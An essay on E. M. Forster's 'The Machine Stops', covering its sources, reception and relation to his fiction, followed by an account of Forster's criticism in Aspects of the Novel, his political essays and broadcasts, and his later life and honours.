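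Forster was probably attacking the ideas of *A Modern Utopia* while borrowing his setting from other works by Wells. Part of that setting may go back to Wells's article "The Man of the Year Million" (1893). According to James Gunn's *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow*, the article imagined humanity's descendants living underground, in galleries linked to the surface by ventilating shafts. Kuno escapes through such a shaft, though that doesn't prove Forster had read the article.

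Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, identifies aestheticism, the late-Victorian movement whose followers wanted to experience the world through art, as a second target alongside Wells. That would help to explain why the people in the story lecture one another on the music of the Brisbane school while the Machine decays around them. The satire of Wells doesn't explain this as well, since a society of Wellsian planners would presumably have kept someone who could repair the Machine.

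The other source is Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they will evolve into its masters. Butler wrote in the novel that machines "serve that they may rule". Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the idea to a letter he sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, in which he suggested that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. By the time of the novel, he had added the worry that the human body might become "purely rudimentary" once machines did its work.

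Forster acknowledged the debt in an essay on *Erewhon* called "A Book That Influenced Me". In the part Kerns quotes, which is about technique, he says he liked the idea of "muddling up the actual and the impossible" until nobody can tell them apart, and had sometimes tried it himself. Butler's influence on the story's ideas is easy to see in Vashti, who has no teeth or hair and can barely walk. But Forster's Machine wears out, whereas Butler feared machines that kept improving.

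### The other stories and the novels

According to Literariness' *Analysis of E. M. Forster's Stories* (2020), a typical Forster story gives someone with a questioning mind a glimpse of a better life, usually by magic, and makes everyone else suspicious of him. Kuno in "The Machine Stops" fits this well, except that he gets his glimpse by exercising and climbing a ladder. In "The Celestial Omnibus", a boy takes a bus to a heaven full of great writers and their characters. Mr Bons, who owns seven copies of Shelley, goes with him and falls back to earth, because he has learnt to revere books without trusting anything he sees for himself. A lecturer on the French Revolution in "The Machine Stops" recommends a similar distrust of direct observation to his audience.

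Vashti's terror also has a precedent in Forster's fiction. She shrinks from the tunnel outside her room, "seized with the terrors of direct experience". EBSCO's account of the stories says that direct experience of the world comes as panic in Forster's work, and this gives "The Story of a Panic" its title.

The stars and the hills were also long-standing interests of Forster's. In their first conversation, Kuno, who has rediscovered Orion, tells his mother that some stars look to him like a man with a sword. She finds the idea original but not very good. Kerns reports, from Forster's biography of his great-aunt, that as a boy Forster made the maids and nurses come out to look at the constellations with him and was cross when they couldn't learn them. Orion also appears in "The Point of It", where it reminds a dead man in hell of his youth. A faun lives on the chalk downs in "The Curate's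 Friend", and Stephen Wonham, the rough half-brother in *The Longest Journey*, belongs to the same part of England.

Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, thinks the story contains the chief elements of Forster's symbolic world, and its parallels with the novels are easy to see. Like the Wilcoxes in their motor cars in *Howards End*, Vashti crosses whole countries without wanting to see them. Seegert connects Kuno's wish to meet his mother face to face with "Only connect", which Forster published a year later. Humanists UK quotes a passage from the same novel about man leaving psychology to the specialist, "as if he should leave his dinner to be eaten by a steam-engine". Forster had already made this idea literal in the story, where Vashti, when her audience falls silent, first calls "a friend who was a specialist in sympathy".

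"The Machine Stops" is unusual for Forster in other ways. There is no god or faun, the blindness affects almost everybody, and the two people who finally reach each other are a mother, Vashti, and her grown son, Kuno. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* quotes Forster as saying in 1930 that "two people pulling each other into salvation" was the only theme he found worthwhile. Vashti and Kuno do this a few minutes before they die. The future was also an unusual setting for him, and he sounds half apologetic about it in the 1928 foreword, where he says that Fantasy flies there "with even less justification" than over English and Italian holidays.

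LitCharts calls "The Machine Stops" the only work of science fiction Forster published. He wrote another, "Little Imber", in 1961, when he was in his eighties. It is set in a future where men have become scarce, and was published only after his death. Taylor and Dorin are therefore wrong to call "The Machine Stops" his only work of science fiction, though "Little Imber" has more in common with *Maurice* than with the earlier story.

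The most serious objections are to Forster's account of what has gone wrong. At the end his narrator mourns "beautiful naked man", strangled in the garments he has woven, and says that all was well while he could take them off at will. Jonsson replies that human beings depended on tools long before these "centuries of wrong" and can't simply shed them. In her view, the people of the Machine die because they have adapted to one narrow place and shut out everything around it, not because they have adapted at all.

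She is right about the narrator's speech, but less clearly about Kuno. He would like to go out naked, but he says "Better thus than not at all" and climbs the shaft on a metal ladder with a respirator, hygienic clothes and food tablets.

Seegert asks the harder question of why touching someone should count as more real than seeing them on a screen, if the body is itself only a means by which the world reaches us. The story's best answer is its first conversation, in which Vashti can't tell whether her son is sad because the blue plate loses something that contact in person carries. A better plate would solve that problem, but Forster plainly wants more. He never quite says what, beyond calling it the "imponderable bloom" of human contact, like the bloom on a grape.

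### Its reputation

Early reviewers took the story seriously. Classics of Science Fiction's *When Did E. M. Forster's The Machine Stops Become Science Fiction* (2020) reprints three American notices from 1928. The Hartford Courant compared the story with Wells and thought people had already achieved some of the wonders in it. The Brooklyn Times Union wondered whether it was a travesty on birth control. In New Zealand, the Evening Post's *Shifting the Blame* (1933) retold it in an article on whether machinery was enslaving people, a question that by then concerned practical men as well as novelists.

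Literary critics mostly preferred Forster's mythological fantasies to "The Machine Stops". The Spectator's *Mr. Forster's Stories* (1948) picked out "The Story of a Panic" and "The Celestial Omnibus" and did not mention it. In 1962 K. W. Gransden called it "the longest and most tedious of the stories", and in 1965 Alan Wilde found it "too schematic" and "too didactic". Wilde has a point, since the narrator does lecture. But the scheme is also the part of the story that has lasted. It makes each step towards the collapse seem reasonable to the people taking it, which a looser story would not have done.

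Science fiction readers were kinder to "The Machine Stops". *Classics of Science Fiction* credits the anthologist Groff Conklin with first including it in a science fiction collection, in 1950. It later appeared in *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame* (1973), for which members of the Science Fiction Writers of America voted on the best stories from before 1965. The BBC broadcast a television version, directed by Philip Saville, in the series *Out of the Unknown* on 6 October 1966. Ten years later, the Open University gave the first chapter to students on a course about telecommunication systems.

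The internet made the story famous again. The Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015) argued that Forster's real insight was that technology drives people apart while seeming to bring them together. Engelsberg Ideas collects later tributes, including those of Will Gompertz of the BBC, who called the story a breathtakingly accurate description of lockdown life in 2020, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet and said the story sounded like everybody on Zoom.

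These comparisons fit the story's equipment better than its people. In lockdown many people longed to see their families, whereas Vashti has to be talked into visiting her son and is eager to leave. The writer Paul Kingsnorth, who calls the global economy "the Machine", saw failing supply chains as a first sign that it might be faltering. His comparison is closer to the second half of the story, which the tributes tend to neglect.

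Some readers say Forster also foresaw artificial intelligence. Taylor and Dorin argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, that the Mending Apparatus is an early picture of a machine that maintains itself. To count as a mind, the Machine would need purposes of its own, and the story gives little sign of any. Kuno does say that it proceeds, "but not to our goal", and the worms search the hollow as if they were hunting. Forster also writes that Kuno was not a type that the Machine "desired to hand on", but the sentence before explains that the Committee had refused to let him become a father, so the desire is the Committee's. Later a lecturer announces what the Machine would wish. Kuno himself says only that it would let people die if it could work without them, which Jonsson takes to mean that it is indifferent. The poetry machine is probably the closest thing in the story to present-day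 AI, and Forster mentions it only to say that its rhymes have gone wrong.

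## Essays, lectures, broadcasts and the return to King's

After the novels Forster had a second career as a critic, essayist and broadcaster. According to Bradshaw, he began reviewing for newspapers and journals in 1919 and was briefly literary editor of the *Daily Herald* in 1920. *A Passage to India* then made him so famous that people wanted his opinions on other subjects. In 1927 he gave the Clark Lectures, an annual series on English literature at Trinity College, Cambridge, and by 1932 he was broadcasting regularly on BBC radio. He could still defend friendship and liberty in essays, though the law kept him from publishing the novels he wanted to write.

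### *Aspects of the Novel*

Forster published the lectures in October 1927 as *Aspects of the Novel*. He kept their talkative tone, he explained, "in case nothing should be left at all". Clark lecturers were supposed to discuss a period of English literature, and he spent the first lecture explaining why he would not do so. He thought most critics who sort novels by date haven't read enough of them to do it properly, and he included himself among these "pseudo-scholars". Instead he asked his audience to imagine all the English novelists writing at the same time in one circular room. He then read out a passage by Samuel Richardson and one by Henry James, which sound similar although the two men wrote 150 years apart.

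Forster says a novel has to tell a story, though he wishes it didn't. He defines a story as events told in the order they happen, and says its only merit is making people want to know what comes next. His example is "The king died and then the queen died." If the queen dies of grief, the same two deaths make a plot, because the first causes the second. In a third version, the queen dies and nobody knows why until it turns out that she died of grief for the king. The reader learns the effect before the cause and has to remember the queen's death until it is explained. A plot therefore needs readers with memory and intelligence, while a story needs only curious ones. *A Passage to India* begins like the third version, but nobody ever finds out what happened to Adela in the cave.

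Forster thinks we read about characters partly because we can't know real people very well. In life "perfect knowledge is an illusion", whereas a novelist can show us everything a character thinks and hides. He divides characters into flat and round. A flat character is built around a single idea, and one sentence can sum it up. Mrs Micawber's whole character in *David Copperfield* is her promise never to desert Mr Micawber, which she keeps. A round character can surprise us convincingly. Lady Bertram in Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park* spends most of the book on a sofa with her pug, but when her daughters disgrace themselves she sees how serious it is. Forster says that Austen makes her round for one sentence and then lets her go flat again. He sees merit in flat characters because they are easy to recognise and remember, and he admits that Dickens used them brilliantly.

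The Spectator's *A Literary Mystification* (1927) objected to both examples. The reviewer thought Mrs Micawber "a rich, round character", given all she has to say about her Papa and the branch of her family in Plymouth, and thought Lady Bertram's moment of insight only showed how flat she was. Forster could reply that a character like Mrs Micawber can have many quirks and still never surprise anyone. Lady Bertram is harder for him to defend, because he defines flatness by how few ideas go into a character but tests for roundness by whether the reader is surprised, and readers differ. Someone who expects Lady Bertram to repeat her husband's opinions won't be surprised when she repeats them about her daughters. The distinction describes a character's effect on a reader better than it sorts characters into two kinds. The critic James Wood has since had doubts about "rounded" characters too,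 and Prospect's *More theory, please* agrees with him that flat ones can give just as much pleasure.

Forster ends *Aspects of the Novel* with pattern and rhythm, two ways of giving a novel beauty. Pattern is the shape of the whole book. In James's *The Ambassadors*, Strether goes to Paris to bring home a young American, Chad Newsome, whose family think the city has ruined him. Strether falls under its spell and stays to defend it, while Chad will eventually go home to the family business. The two men change places, so Forster compares the book to an hour-glass. He admired the workmanship, but he thought James had achieved it by leaving out most of human life, and complained that the clothes of James's characters "will not take off". James and H. G. Wells had quarrelled over whether a novel needs this kind of unity, and Forster sided with Wells, whose utopias he had attacked eighteen years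 before in "The Machine Stops".

Forster defines rhythm as "repetition plus variation". His example is a short musical phrase in Proust, which Swann hears when he is in love and again when he is jealous. Hundreds of pages later it comes back, altered, in a different piece of music. The reader forgets it in between, and Forster thinks rhythm should come and go in this way, whereas a pattern is always present. A good example from his own fiction is the echo in *A Passage to India*, which comes back to trouble Adela until she withdraws her charge. He warns that rhythm handled badly hardens into a symbol and trips the reader up. Virginia Woolf made much the same complaint that year about the bookcase in *Howards End*.

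None of this amounts to a theory, and Forster didn't want one. Kermode, in *Fiction and E.M. Forster*, quotes a 1944 broadcast in which Forster said that the novel "has not any rules". Gary Day's *Forster as literary critic* (2007) remarks that every student of English once knew the book's main distinctions, and that teachers interested in theory now disdain them. The New Republic's *The Art Of Noticing* notes that people still quote them although subtler ones exist. The king and queen example probably deserves to last longest, because it uses two short sentences to separate story from plot, which most readers treat as one.

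### "What I Believe"

Forster published "What I Believe" in 1938, when Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin were all in power. He disliked creeds, but thought that anyone living among so many militant ones needed a creed in self-defence. His begins with personal relationships. He accepts that psychologists have shown we don't know ourselves, let alone other people, so in theory we can't rely on anybody. But he thinks that in practice we do and must, because without some trust there would be nothing to build on.

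People who join movements and causes are expected to put personal relationships second. Forster hated causes, and wrote that if he had to choose between betraying his country and betraying his friend, "I hope I should have the guts to betray my country." He added that this would not have shocked Dante, who put Brutus and Cassius at the bottom of hell for betraying their friend Caesar. Forster didn't expect many people to face this choice, and he accepted that the State would punish those who chose as he did.

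He then asks which kind of government leaves most room for such relationships. In the version of *What I Believe* (1939) that he later collected, he calls democracy "less hateful than other contemporary forms of government". He says it assumes that individuals matter and doesn't divide them into "the bossers and the bossed". It also gives a better chance to the people he most admires, who want to create or discover something and don't care about power. They include artists and scientists, as well as people who bring up their children decently or help their neighbours. He gives democracy one cheer for allowing variety and another for allowing criticism, and keeps the third for love. Lazutin (2025), in *The Ideas of Democracy in E. M. Forster's Journalism*, takes this as ambivalence, since Forster sees the faults of democracy and still prefers it to the alternatives. That is fair, but Forster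 withheld the third cheer as much from politics in general as from democracy, because he did not think any form of government deserved to be loved.

He also concedes that all societies, including democratic ones, rest on force. But he argues that everything worth having happens in the intervals when nobody is using force, and that the purpose of a civilisation is to make these intervals last.

The usual objection is that private loyalty is no basis for politics, since a man who betrays his country for one friend may get other people's friends killed. Forster's sentence looked worse after the war, when it came out that Soviet spies had been recruited at Cambridge and that two of them, Guy Burgess and Anthony Blunt, had been Apostles. Fleming (2001) reports that conservatives routinely ridiculed Forster as a cheerleader for such people, and argues that they were wrong and unimaginative.

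Forster could answer part of this objection, since he never suggested running a country on friendship. In "Tolerance", a talk he broadcast in July 1941, he said that love works in private life but fails in public affairs, because nobody can love people he has never met. For strangers he recommended tolerance, which "merely means putting up with people", according to the extract in WIST, a collection of quotations. He thought tolerance dull and negative, but believed that rebuilding after the war would depend on it. On this view, democracy protects both love between friends and tolerance between strangers.

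Forster has no good answer for cases where the two rules conflict, such as when a friend is a spy. He was probably thinking of governments that wanted people to inform on their friends, and his sentence is a good one against them. It is much weaker as a general rule, because it depends on the country being in the wrong.

### Civil liberties and the wartime talks

Most of his public work followed from the second of his two cheers for democracy, the one for allowing criticism. In March 1934 he became the first president of the National Council for Civil Liberties, the forerunner of the campaign group Liberty. In June 1935 he told an international congress of writers in Paris that English freedom was real but did not extend to the subject peoples of the Empire. He feared a fascist coup in England less than what he called "Fabio-Fascism", in which a government gradually takes away freedom through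 respectable laws. A month later he politely turned down the presidency of the London centre of PEN, the international writers' association, but remained an active member.

In 1940 Forster gave anti-Nazi talks on the BBC, and he went on broadcasting throughout the war. George Orwell, who produced talks for the BBC's Indian service from 1941 to 1943, commissioned book reviews from him. As the author of *A Passage to India*, Forster was a natural choice. He was also a critic of British rule speaking to Indians on a British government's wartime service, and he dealt with that conflict by talking about books.

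Forster opposed censorship in articles, on committees and in letters to the press. In 1928, when the authorities were trying to suppress *The Well of Loneliness*, Radclyffe Hall's novel about love between women, he and Virginia Woolf published a joint letter of protest. In 1960 he gave evidence for the defence when the Crown prosecuted Penguin Books for publishing D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A new law allowed the defence to call experts on a book's literary merit. The jury acquitted Penguin. Forster, then eighty-one, had still not published *Maurice* because he feared the same kind of prosecution.

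He also spoke for organised humanism. According to The Freethinker, he was a leading member of the Cambridge Humanists from 1946 and became their president in 1959. People at the time said that Bertrand Russell was the head of humanism and Forster its heart, according to Five Books.

### "The Challenge of Our Time"

Forster gave his fullest account of what he thought was wrong with his own outlook in "The Challenge of Our Time", a BBC talk of 1946. He described himself as belonging to the tail end of Victorian liberalism. He said it had been humane, curious and in favour of free speech, but that people like him had lived on dividends without noticing that the money came from exploiting the poor at home and subject peoples abroad. He was glad that both were now rebelling. The talk goes further than *Howards End*, where Margaret asks little about where her money comes from.

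He therefore accepted economic planning. Without controls and ration books, he said, millions of people would have nothing to eat and nowhere to live. He opposed planning what people think, because governments that do so end up with censors and secret police. He wanted "planning for the body and not for the spirit", but recognised that it is hard to say where one stops and the other starts.

His example was the country around Rooks Nest, his childhood home. That year the government had decided to build a new town for 60,000 people there, at Stevenage, and the farmers he had known since boyhood were going to lose their land. He admitted that people must have houses, and mentioned friends in north London bringing up four children in two rooms. But he still felt that something irreplaceable was being destroyed. Houses meet a bodily need, so by his own rule he should have let the planners build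 them. He called it a collision of loyalties and left it unresolved. That was honest, but it also shows that his rule fails in the first hard case he applies it to.

Speaking less than a year after the atomic bombs fell on Japan, Forster was harsher about scientists. Governments that feared one another paid for scientists' work and sheltered them from ordinary life, which he thought made them poor judges of what ordinary people wanted. He was happy for them to plan for people's bodies, but didn't trust their assurances that they would leave minds alone.

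### The two King's fellowships

Some reference works list a fellowship at King's for Forster in 1927, though Bradshaw's chronology omits it. The fellowship was formally separate from the Clark Lectures, which belong to Trinity. It was almost certainly a temporary post that made few demands on him. He went on living in Surrey with his mother, rented a flat in London, and spent three months touring southern Africa in 1929. King's would also have had no reason to make him an honorary fellow later if he had still been an ordinary one.

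Forster's honorary fellowship at King's, awarded in January 1946, changed his life. It carried no teaching duties. His mother had died in March 1945, aged ninety, and he had to give up the house they had shared. In November 1946, at sixty-seven, he moved into rooms at King's, which he kept until he died, along with a flat in Chiswick. He was free to spend his time there talking to people, which was what he had first liked about the college.

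### Last books and honours

Forster collected his essays twice, in *Abinger Harvest* (1936) and *Two Cheers for Democracy* (1951). Reviewing the second, the historian Jacques Barzun thought it was obviously the work of a novelist, full of dialogue and vivid settings. His review, which IWP Books reprinted in *The Liberal in Stubborn Mood* (2024), singles out Forster's account, in "exquisite slow motion", of a chicken casserole spilling over his only good suit in South Africa. Forster is always present in the essays but never tries to be the most important person in them, and Barzun thought this was what Forster meant by being a democrat.

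A month after the book appeared, Benjamin Britten's opera *Billy Budd* premiered. Forster wrote the libretto with Eric Crozier, from Herman Melville's story about a young sailor who is falsely accused of mutiny and kills his accuser with a blow. Captain Vere knows that Billy is good, but he upholds the law and lets him hang. Vere's choice is close to the one Forster described in "What I Believe", but he decides the other way, and the decision still haunts him as an old man.

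*The Hill of Devi* (1953) draws on Forster's letters from Dewas, where he had worked for the Maharajah. He also wrote two biographies: *Goldsworthy Lowes Dickinson* (1934), about his Cambridge mentor, and *Marianne Thornton* (1956), about the great-aunt whose legacy had let him become a writer.

Forster declined a knighthood in 1949, but became a Companion of Honour in 1953 and received the Order of Merit on his ninetieth birthday, in 1969. Neither of the later honours carries a title. He was nominated for the Nobel Prize in Literature in twenty-two different years but never won. He died on 7 June 1970 in Coventry, at the home of his friends Bob and May Buckingham.
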